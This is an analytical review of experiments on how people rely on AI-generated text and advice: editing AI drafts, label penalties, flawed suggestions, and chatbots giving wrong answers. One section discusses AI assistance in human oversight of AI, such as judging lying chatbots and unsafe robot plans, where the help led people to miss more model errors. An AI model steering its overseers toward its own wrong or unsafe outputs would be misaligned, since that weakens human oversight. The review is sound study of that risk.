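Light editing is a mistake only if the draft needed more work. When participants edited the abstracts without knowing the source, reviewers accepted 70.6% of the AI-generated ones and 73.0% of the human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. People seem to have brought the AI-generated abstracts to a similar standard with fewer changes, as we would expect if they edited only as much as each draft needed.

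Among the AI-generated drafts, abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted. That could mean that editing helped, or that people who edited more were also better writers. Acceptance was highest in the group that knew an AI had written the draft, although the rise from 70.6% to 77.3% was not significant (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues suggest that the amount of editing partly explains this rise, but that group edited less on average, which should have lowered its acceptance rate.

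The reviewers' decisions are also a rough measure of quality. Their standard was the published abstract, which half of the participants had started from, so someone who changed nothing in a human abstract would have submitted an exact copy of the standard. Yet reviewers rejected more than a quarter of the edited human abstracts, so either participants often made a published abstract worse or the reviewers were hard to predict. Reviews of the unedited drafts would have shown which explanation was right.

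The abstracts contained no planted errors, so the trial could not measure how often people kept false claims. It shows only that people changed fewer characters.

The study can't measure a default effect either, because every participant began with a draft already in the box. Most of the AI's wording appears to have survived. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, still classified 82% of the AI drafts as AI-generated after people edited them without knowing the source, and 77% when they knew it. People may have kept so much because the text was already there or because they thought it was good. Measuring the default effect would have required a comparison group that wrote from the excerpt in an empty box.

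The 297 participants produced 891 edited abstracts, which the main tests treat as independent. But someone who rewrites one abstract heavily will probably rewrite the next one heavily too, so the effective sample is probably smaller than 891. If the correlation between two abstracts edited by the same person were 0.3, the standard errors would be about a quarter larger, and the p-value for the main gap would rise from 0.029 to roughly 0.08. The registration gives no minimum effect that the trial was designed to detect, and it is dated 8 September 2025, two weeks after the listed start of the intervention.

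A $15 bonus gave participants some reason to try, but researchers have more to lose from a bad abstract on their own paper, and they know the work far better than someone who has read only an excerpt. Only 56% of the participants had a degree with computer science as a major or minor subject. They may have relied on how smoothly an abstract read because they had little else to judge it by.

### The penalty for an AI label

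Research on labels often finds that people think less of a text once they know a machine wrote it, the opposite of what we would expect if machine authorship made them trust it more. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed people rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Participants could not tell human from AI-generated text without labels, but when they saw labels they favoured text marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

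*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) also used true and false labels, with passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4. The 556 participants showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards whichever text they believed a human had written.

The largest set of experiments, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), asked 27,491 people to rate creative writing. Participants rated a piece lower if they believed that an AI had written it or helped to write it, largely because it then seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Giving the AI human traits or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce the penalty.

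Authenticity probably matters more in a poem than in an email about building plans, but researchers have also found penalties for disclosed AI use outside fiction. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that disclosure lowered average ratings of both argumentative essays and stories, especially when the AI had contributed new content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made people think content was less accurate but had limited other effects.

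The penalty doesn't always appear, though. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated the same short stories with an AI label, a human label or no label, and the AI label made no reliable difference to the average ratings. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI-written, while those who liked it showed little or no penalty.

Akpinar and colleagues also found no drop in trust when readers knew that AI had written a scientific abstract. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in fully AI-generated abstracts was 0.51 when readers had to guess the source and 0.54 when they knew it. For human-written abstracts, it rose from 0.38 to 0.78. The researchers tested whether these averages differed from zero, not from each other, so it is uncertain whether human authors gained more from being identified.

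A preference for human writing could even help unlabeled AI-generated text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers compared pairs of texts and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Some participants in the editing trial may have made the same mistake and left an AI's abstract alone because they thought a skilled researcher had written it. They would then have been deferring to a supposed human author, which is not automation bias.

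The label penalty is evidence against the idea that people keep AI-generated text because they generally admire machines. But it concerns readers' opinions of a text, and people can think less of a text without editing it more. In the editing trial, people who knew that an AI had written the abstract rated its readability slightly lower (p = 0.06) and were slightly less confident that reviewers would accept it unedited (p = 0.08), but they changed no more of it than people who did not know.

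## Making it harder to refuse, or harder to accept without thinking

Everyone in the abstract-editing trial could change the draft equally easily, so the trial could not show whether people keep AI-generated text because changing it takes work. Two other experiments varied how much work participants had to do. In one, participants who had to supply a better answer when they rejected the AI's left more errors uncorrected than those who only had to reject it. In the other, participants who had to write down a reason for accepting or rejecting a suggestion accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than those who didn't.

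### Having to supply the right value

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports. Above each table stood a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. (Companies sort their emissions into three scopes: those from their own operations, those from the electricity they buy, and other indirect ones, such as those from business travel.)

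The researchers had in fact written the values themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made with similar tables, so they knew which values were wrong.

They varied three things and randomly assigned people to the eight possible combinations. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a value as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. For half, the first three values were all correct, and for the rest they were all wrong. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 that everyone received. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and these had the same values for everyone, four wrong and three correct.

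People who had to type a correction marked fewer values as wrong, so they accepted more of the wrong values, as Beck and colleagues had predicted, but also more of the correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

These accuracy figures limit how much harm the requirement can have done. If U is the share of wrong values that people accepted and O is the share of correct values that they marked as wrong, accuracy on the seven tables is

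[4 × (1 − U) + 3 × (1 − O)] / 7

Accuracy can rise by two points while U (the share of wrong values accepted) also rises only if O (the share of correct values rejected) falls by more than U rises. For example, if people accepted three percentage points more of the wrong values, they must have accepted about nine points more of the correct ones, and discrimination would have improved by about six points. Even if accuracy hadn't changed, O would have had to fall by a third more than U rose. So the extra work made people more reluctant to object to a value, but it doesn't seem to have made them worse at telling right values from wrong ones.

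The requirement to supply a replacement may even have prevented some mistakes. Someone who vaguely suspects a value has to look for a better one in the table, and may reconsider if nothing fits. One correct value, from a BlackBerry report, was hard to recognise without knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Some of those who had to supply a replacement may have accepted this value because they couldn't find an alternative, but the researchers did not test this.

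The kind of error mattered much more than the extra typing. Participants caught 82% of the values with misread digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of the values that broke the rules about which values count, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The flawed-acceptance rate therefore ranged from 18% to 69% within the same task. People can compare two numbers quickly, but they have to understand the rule to notice that a value shouldn't count.

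A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those more sceptical of AI were more accurate, and those who liked it accepted more of the wrong values. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for these and for the experimental conditions. This fits automation bias, since people's opinion of machines should not affect how they read a number in a table.

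But the sceptics also marked more of the correct values as wrong, so part of their advantage may have come from a general readiness to object. Four of the seven values were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. If only one value in twenty had been wrong, most of the sceptics' extra objections would probably have been mistaken, and the sceptics might have been less accurate than the enthusiasts. People also came to the study with their own attitudes, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways that made them better at the task.

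The bonus had no meaningful effect. It was worth less than eight pence on average, since only one person in ten could win it, and more money would not have helped people who did not understand the rules. The accuracy of the first three values did not affect later answers either. According to the checking rule, three errors in a row should have made people check more carefully, but anyone who missed those errors had no reason to change. Three tables may also be too few to produce the gradual loss of vigilance that Parasuraman and Manzey described.

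Every group saw a value from the AI when reading the tables, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made on their own, or whether they would have trusted the same values less if a person had supplied them.

### Having to give a reason

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran the experiment in *Think Before You Accept* during a data science class at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to settle a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then generated eight suggestions for improving each proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed.

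Each flawed suggestion had a different problem. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with nonexistent references. Another recommended a data source irrelevant to the proposal, and a third interpreted possible results illogically. The last told students to put their main hypothesis after a long background section, which is the wrong structure for a proposal. Tao checked 152 of the suggestions by hand and found that 147, including all the flawed ones, were as intended.

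Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of three ways of responding. In the selection-only group, 65 students had to accept or reject each suggestion. In the justification group, 64 students also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The remaining 62 could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some of them, much as in commercial chatbots.

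| | Accept or reject each suggestion | Accept or reject each suggestion and give a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Having to write reasons lowered students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points, so the average student accepted about one fewer of the four. The reduction was statistically significant for each flaw. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly. This rise was not significant, but it counts against the idea that students who had to write reasons simply rejected more of everything. Discrimination between sound and flawed suggestions nearly tripled.

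The overall acceptance rate hides most of this change, since it fell only from 73% to about 64%.

In the group with an accept-all option, 32.3% of students chose it. Because of a configuration error, students who chose to accept some of the suggestions could pick only one. The group's first choices between all, none and some are still valid, but the later selections are not, so Tao and colleagues could not calculate how often this group accepted flawed suggestions.

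The difference in wholesale acceptance between students who gave reasons and those who only made selections was not quite significant (p = 0.068), and it explains only part of the result. Among students who did not accept everything, the averages imply that those who only made selections accepted about 49% of the flawed suggestions, compared with about 30% for those who had to give reasons. Having to give reasons therefore seems to have helped students who were already selective to choose better, although it may also have changed which students were left in each group.

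Students who accepted every suggestion were faster than the others. In the selection-only group, they took a median of 53 seconds for all eight suggestions, or less than seven seconds each, while the other students took 121 seconds. In the justification group, the medians were 123 seconds for students who accepted everything and 297 seconds for the others. Giving reasons took much longer, so some of the benefit may have come from spending more time with the suggestions, regardless of what the students wrote. Adding a group that had to wait just as long without writing anything would have tested this.

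Many of the reasons were shallow. Students most often justified accepting a flawed suggestion with vague praise, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others relied on a general principle. One accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice", even though the references didn't exist. Students also repeated the benefits described in the suggestion, especially when they accepted the unsuitable structure for its supposed effect on flow or readability.

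Students who rejected flawed suggestions didn't always see what was wrong with them. Most who rejected the illogical interpretation identified its error. Many who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure wrote only that the change was unnecessary, and some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. They may have noticed more than they wrote down. But a student who rejects an irrelevant dataset because the proposal is already long enough may accept the same kind of mistake in a shorter one.

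The requirement therefore worked even though the written reasons were often poor. Perhaps having to write a reason made students reread each suggestion, and that was enough to catch some flaws. It would not be enough to catch an invented reference that looks real, because recognising one usually takes a search or knowledge of the field, and a student can write "stronger evidence" without either.

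### Why the two requirements had different effects

In the emissions task, accepting the AI's value took one click, while rejecting it meant finding and typing another number. Like a default, the AI's value was easier to keep than to change. In the classroom, students had to write a reason whether they accepted or rejected, so accepting saved them no work.

Equal effort can't be the whole explanation, though. In the selection-only group, accepting a suggestion also took as much work as rejecting it, yet students accepted 65% of the flawed ones. In that group, 30.8% of students accepted every suggestion, compared with 32.3% in the group that could accept them all with a single choice. With so few students, the true difference could be about 15 percentage points in either direction, but there is no sign that removing the shortcut helped much by itself. Having to give a reason seems to have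 mattered more than making the effort equal.

The checking rule suggests why. A student who has to write about a suggestion must spend time on it anyway, so looking for a flaw takes little extra effort. But someone who must replace every wrong value saves work by not finding any.

If the architect's mail program had required her to justify deleting its sentence about Friday, she would have had another reason to keep it. A prompt asking where the agreed day came from, shown before she sent the reply, would have made her look at the client's message. But a general request for a reason might not have helped, because she could have typed "confirms the date" without checking the date.

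This comparison is an inference, because the experiments differed in much more than who had to do extra work. One used paid online participants who looked for a number in a table, and the other used students who judged advice about their own writing. The correct emissions value was usually on the screen, whereas judging some of the flawed suggestions required outside knowledge. Neither experiment included the other's requirement.

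The emissions task could directly test whether balancing the work of accepting and rejecting helps. Some participants would have to point to the right cell in the table only when they rejected a value, while others would have to do so whether they accepted or rejected it. If balance helps, the second group should accept fewer wrong values. They would also have to give evidence instead of an opinion, which might prevent empty reasons like those the students wrote. Pointing to a cell might not be enough for values that broke the counting rules, since the wrong number could appear in the table.

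Among students who did not accept everything, having to give reasons added about three minutes and led to roughly one fewer flawed suggestion accepted. Three minutes is worth spending to keep an invented reference out of a research proposal, but not to improve a polite closing line in an email. Tao and colleagues cite a report that some Australian instructors already ask students for 50 to 75 words on each AI output they use or reject. If students had to write that much about trivial suggestions, they would have a strong incentive to reuse one generic explanation.

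### Accountability and forced deliberation

Researchers had already tried to make people think before they followed a machine. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the flight-simulator experiment, by contrast, telling students to verify directives did not help. People may treat an instruction to verify as a formality, but prepare differently when they expect to answer for the result.

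A written reason creates some accountability if somebody will read it. But students in the classroom experiment responded anonymously, so an instructor could not tell who had made a poor decision. All three groups also knew that a class discussion would follow. The difference between the groups therefore probably came more from writing than from fear of being judged, although students may still have imagined someone reading their comments.

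Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt a quick decision, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). An interface may make people wait for the AI's advice, show it only when they ask for it, or have them make their own decision first. People overrelied on the AI less with these features than with interfaces that simply explained its recommendation.

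However, people disliked these designs and gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced overreliance the most. A company that judges its software by satisfaction scores would therefore tend to remove the features that protect users best.

People who dislike a delay or a question have to put up with it in an experiment, but at work, if they can choose their tools, they can switch to a program without one. An employer or a teacher can require the slower program, which is one reason results from a classroom may not carry over to software that people install for themselves.

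These interfaces intervene at different moments. People who have to decide before seeing the advice have their own answer to compare it with. The students in the justification group had already read the AI's suggestion when they began to write, and several borrowed its arguments. People who write their reasons afterwards may be defending a decision that the suggestion has already shaped.

### Help with checking that makes people miss errors

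If people lack the time or knowledge to check an AI's work, another option is to have AI help them check it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a study led by Sampura Research, tested this on 3,957 questions from eight collections. The tasks included answering factual questions, deciding whether a chatbot was lying and judging whether a robot's plan was safe. The 416 participants gave 35,613 judgements, and the researchers took the most common of three people's answers to each question as the committee's answer.

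Some participants worked without help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, with no indication of which one Sonnet considered most likely. In a third condition, Google's Gemini model split the question into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Participants could edit these answers and had to supply any that were missing.

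The researchers also had each model answer every question alone. The table compares the committees' accuracy on questions the relevant model got right with their accuracy on those it got wrong. The percentages for questions a model got right are approximations derived from the study's other figures.

| Questions | Without help | With possible answers from Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
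| Sonnet alone was right | 76% | 84% |
| Sonnet alone was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

| Questions | Without help | With parts filled in by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini alone was right | 78% | 89% |
| Gemini alone was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet alone got about 1,370 of the 3,957 questions wrong. Committees answered about 500 of these correctly without help and about 280 with Sonnet's suggestions, a loss of about 220. On the questions Sonnet got right, committees with suggestions gained about 190 correct answers. These gains don't make up for the losses if the goal is for people to catch a model's mistakes, because they came on questions where the model needed no correction.

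The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% is only an indirect measure of the change in the share of AI errors that people noticed. The figures sort questions by what the model answered when it worked alone, not by the answers participants saw. For two of the collections, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it was helping people. Participants may therefore have seen wrong answers to questions that the model alone got right, and right answers to questions it got wrong.

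The responses to Sonnet's suggestions provide more direct evidence. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, participants who chose from the list did worse than if they had chosen at random. Only 11% of them picked the right answer in the questions about lying chatbots, and 16% did in a set that asked which of two replies a person had preferred.

Participants did not know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Sonnet may have written a more convincing rationale for the answer it favoured, in which case the effect came from how the text read as much as from who wrote it. The questions may also have misled both people and the model. Committees without help also did poorly on the questions Sonnet got wrong, answering 36.7% of them correctly, compared with 62.5% of all questions. Whatever the reason, listing the right answer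 was not enough to make people choose it.

Gemini's help looked more like a default, because it put answers into the boxes. In the collection on cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. Participants were supposed to contribute what the model did not know, but they mostly reviewed what it had written. Their accuracy where the model was wrong fell by about as much as it did with Sonnet's list, which filled in nothing. A ready-made answer can apparently sway people even when it isn't already in the box, but the two kinds of help came from different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the kind of help.

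Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about when it is right to treat groups of people differently. But on factual questions that a search could settle, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Committees without help answered about four in five of these factual questions correctly in the portion the researchers kept for testing. Some people may have searched the web when they had no suggestions, but not when they had three plausible answers to choose from. That would be satisficing, but the study has no record of who searched.

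The robot plans show why the direction of the errors matters. Without help, committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans as unsafe, compared with 84.9% with suggestions from Gemini and 81.2% with suggestions from Sonnet. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so a supervisor who looked only at average accuracy might miss that people were approving more of the unsafe plans.

These differences do not establish that the help caused the errors. Shi and colleagues recruited people for the conditions in separate studies between July and August 2026, and their records do not show random assignment. Some groups were also small. Eleven people made all the unassisted judgements on 640 robot plans, about 175 judgements each, so a few unusually careful people could have raised the baseline. The same pattern appeared with both kinds of help, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both comparisons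 used the same unassisted participants.

The researchers found and fixed two problems that would have distorted the comparison. Some early questions had more than seven unassisted answers but only about three assisted ones, and a larger group's combined answer is more accurate even if its members are no better. On the cultural questions, their software had also discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. This error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of Gemini's help on those questions.

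Instead of helping people decide, an organisation could collect answers from the person and the model separately and then choose between them. In this study, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But that requires knowing which of them is right. Shi and colleagues tried many rules based mainly on how confident people and models were, and even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. People who had Gemini's help were also more confident, so a rule based on confidence chose their answers more often.

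Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence but not the model's conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI-generated text. According to Shi and colleagues, people in that study relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. A program that showed the architect the client's sentence about Wednesday would have given her what she needed to fill in the date, while one that offered "Friday", "Thursday" and "Wednesday" with a reason for each might have led her back to the wrong day.

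## Chatbot answers that were requested and answers that simply appeared

The architect did not ask for the draft that appeared in the reply box. Someone who uses a chatbot has to decide to ask a question, and then has to move the answer to where it is needed. If people accept machine-written text mainly because it is already there, they should rely less on an answer they had to request. Two groups of researchers have measured how often people rely on wrong chatbot answers, and one of them compared requested answers with answers that appeared automatically.

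### Reasoning questions and an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

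In the first experiment, 121 people answered the questions alone and 238 had a GPT-4o chat window they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation in both cases.

In Shaw and Nave's study, participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time, a difference of about 13 percentage points. The researchers describe this as cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

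Both percentages cover only the questions on which people asked the chatbot. Participants consulted it on 52.8% of the questions for which it had a wrong answer ready, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions. Participants chose when to ask, and those who trusted AI more asked more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The 79.8% therefore gives extra weight to the people most inclined to rely on the chatbot, and it doesn't measure how often people would have followed the wrong answers if everyone had seen them.

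Accuracy is easier to interpret because it covers every question, whether or not people asked the chatbot. Participants without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Participants with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The researchers assigned people and answers at random, so the chatbot must have caused the 25-point gain and the 14-point loss.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the followed wrong answers did harm. If the chat window made no difference on questions where people didn't use it, the whole loss of 14.3 points came from the 52.8% of questions where they did, or about 27 points on those questions. Out of every 100 wrong answers that people looked up, they followed about 80, but only about 27 replaced a correct response. When they followed the others, they would probably have been wrong anyway, often in the same way,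 because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first.

This makes the word "surrender" doubtful for some of the cases. Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. But if a participant has already arrived at 10 cents and asks the chatbot to confirm it, she has done some thinking, though not very well, and her answer looks the same as that of someone who copied without thinking at all.

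Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers grew.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, all 485 participants had the chatbot, and about half had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit did not make participants more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). Those with the limit followed fewer of its right answers (67.4% against 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time before entering them.

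Shaw and Nave describe correct AI answers as a buffer against time pressure, but their pooled results give this little support. The time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people had no chatbot and when the chatbot was right. The evidence for a buffer comes from people who used the chatbot at least twice. Under the time limit, their accuracy on questions it got right fell by only about nine points, but they were in that group because they had chosen to use the chatbot.

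The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they were right. The first two rows of the table cover only the questions where people consulted the chatbot.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
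| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

With payment and feedback, discrimination rose from about 8 points to about 35, a gain similar to that of Tao's students when they had to write reasons. But payment and feedback also made people much better at the questions when they had no chatbot. Compared with working alone, wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their scores by about 12 points without payment and feedback and about 19 points with them. People rejected more wrong answers, but there is no sign that the wrong answers did less damage. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

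Shaw and Nave always combined payment with feedback, so their experiment can't show which of them helped. The bonus in the emissions task came without feedback and made no meaningful difference. Feedback did matter in a study by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, which argued for one of two possible answers. When they learned the correct answer after each discussion, an assistant with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants did not learn from the conversations alone which assistant to trust.

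In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues found that participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. Automation bias predicts this difference, but the advisers wrote their own arguments, and the AI advisers may have argued better.

### Film questions chosen because the AI got them wrong

Shaw and Nave's participants had to give some answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied whether people with access to AI still admit that they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write about such details online, so language models tend to invent them. The researchers used StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash,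 which got these questions wrong almost every time.

Participants could write "I don't know" or leave the box blank, and the researchers counted both as refusals to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI refused to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it refused 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded replies. The refusal rates were then 44% without access to AI and 3% with it.

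The other three experiments also measured accuracy. Among participants with no money at stake, those without AI answered 27.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. Attempting more questions cannot lower this figure, so the AI must have led some people to give up answers they would have got right, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out.

But most of the additional errors came from questions that people would otherwise have refused to answer. In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, wrong answers rose from about 41% of all questions without AI to 88% with it. This increase reflects a 30 percentage point fall in refusals and a 17 point fall in correct answers.

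Participants were also much more confident in their answers when they had AI. In the third experiment, the only one that measured confidence, their average rating when no money was at stake was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

The researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for refusals, to see whether people would refuse more often when mistakes cost them money. Answering therefore paid only if the answer was more likely to be right than wrong. Refusals barely changed when the instructions mentioned the terms only at the start. With a reminder at every question, refusals rose from 32% to 41% without AI, but only from 2% to 8% with it. At these rates, the average participant lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 cents without it.

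Money made people more cautious about asking the AI. In the experiment with reminders, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase refusals less when AI was available, but none of the three experiments gave significant support for this.

### Requested and displayed answers compared

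In the fourth experiment, participants with AI had to ask for each answer. The fifth experiment used the same questions, recorded AI answers and payment terms, but an answer appeared automatically with every question. The table shows the results of both experiments, including those for each experiment's group without AI.

| | No AI | AI on request | No AI | AI displayed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
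| Refused, no money at stake | 31.7% | 1.7% | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| Refused, money at stake | 40.7% | 7.8% | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Correct, no money at stake | 27.8% | 10.5% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Correct, money at stake | 26.9% | 16.0% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

AI reduced refusals by 30 to 33 points in both experiments. Accuracy fell by two or three points more when the answers appeared automatically than when people requested them, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

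This similarity is limited evidence because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and did not randomly assign people to requested or displayed answers. Refusals were also already below 2% when people had to ask for answers, so automatic display could hardly lower them further.

The two groups also saw nearly the same amount of advice. With no money at stake, people who had to ask did so for 88% of the questions, so automatic display added an answer on only about one question in eight. It added one on about one in four when money was at stake. Having to ask evidently did little to deter people who faced a question they couldn't answer. The same comparison would be more informative with reasoning questions like Shaw and Nave's, where people asked only about half the time.

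Automatic display might do the most harm on questions people would not have asked the AI about. Someone who remembers the white and red uniforms has no reason to consult the AI, but if its answer, "yellow", appears under the question anyway, she may doubt her memory. That would explain the slightly lower accuracy in the fifth experiment, if the difference is real.

Marcoccia and colleagues don't report how often people copied the AI's answer in either experiment, and accuracy is a poor substitute. Two of the 18 recorded replies matched answers that the researchers' key accepts (a white uniform and a green turtle), so if the coders accepted both, a participant who copied every reply would have got about 11% right on average. With no money at stake, the actual figures were 10.5% and 7.2%. These figures are consistent with people copying almost everything, but people who made wrong guesses of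 their own would also score poorly.

### Whether a displayed answer is a default

Refusing was the default, because participants had to type any answer into an empty box and the researchers counted a blank box as a refusal. An answer that appeared without a request resembled a default, but it led people away from the actual one, so a reluctance to change what is already in place can't explain its effect.

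Two of the mechanisms behind default effects could still have contributed. Copying a displayed answer takes about as little effort as typing "I don't know". Participants may also have seen the answer as a recommendation from the researchers, who had chosen to show it. But participants who asked for an answer got it from a tool the same researchers supplied, so they had similar reasons to copy it.

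The architect's situation was different because the program had already put "Friday" in her reply. The fifth experiment corresponds to a program that shows the sentence in a side panel and leaves her to type it. To separate the effect of inserting text from the effect of offering it unrequested, researchers could run the default-effect test, which puts the same text either in the box or beside it, and add a third group that has to request the text.

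### Whether people were wrong to follow the AI

Relying on the advice may have been sensible even though it was usually wrong, because participants had little reason to expect so many errors. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule out sensible delegation to a reliable tool, but whether a decision is sensible depends on what people know when they make it. Participants never saw the model's name, and the published procedure mentions no feedback on their answers. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to chatbots like these could reasonably have expected good answers.

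Participants also had little else to rely on. In the fourth experiment, when no money was at stake, people without AI were right on only about 41% of the questions they chose to answer. Anyone who expected the AI to do better and could not check had good reason to prefer its answer to a vague memory. The high confidence has a similar explanation, since people who expect a source to be right will feel sure of its answers.

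Marcoccia and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They say they wanted to isolate the effect of having an answer available, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are. They add that nobody has tested whether refusals would fall as far if the advice were usually correct. In that case, fewer refusals would often be an improvement. Their results therefore show how people behave when an AI is wrong, but not how much harm people suffer in ordinary use.

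They also see the effect of money as evidence that AI makes people less willing, rather than less able, to use their own judgement. The checking rule predicts much the same without any bias, because people should take more care when mistakes cost more. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so it's unclear what the extra care consisted of.

Shaw and Nave's participants had less excuse for not checking the chatbot's answers, because they could do so with simple arithmetic. Even so, relying on the chatbot did not lower their overall accuracy. The chatbot was right about half the time, and participants who used it answered about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for people who worked alone.

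The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how reliable a chatbot must be to help. Access raised accuracy by 25.2 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If r is the share of questions it gets right, access helps on average when

25.2 × r > 14.3 × (1 − r)

which is true if r is more than about 36%. A chatbot that was right nine times in ten would raise accuracy by about 21 points, provided that people used it in the same way. But that calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, and the few that people fail to catch may be the expensive ones.

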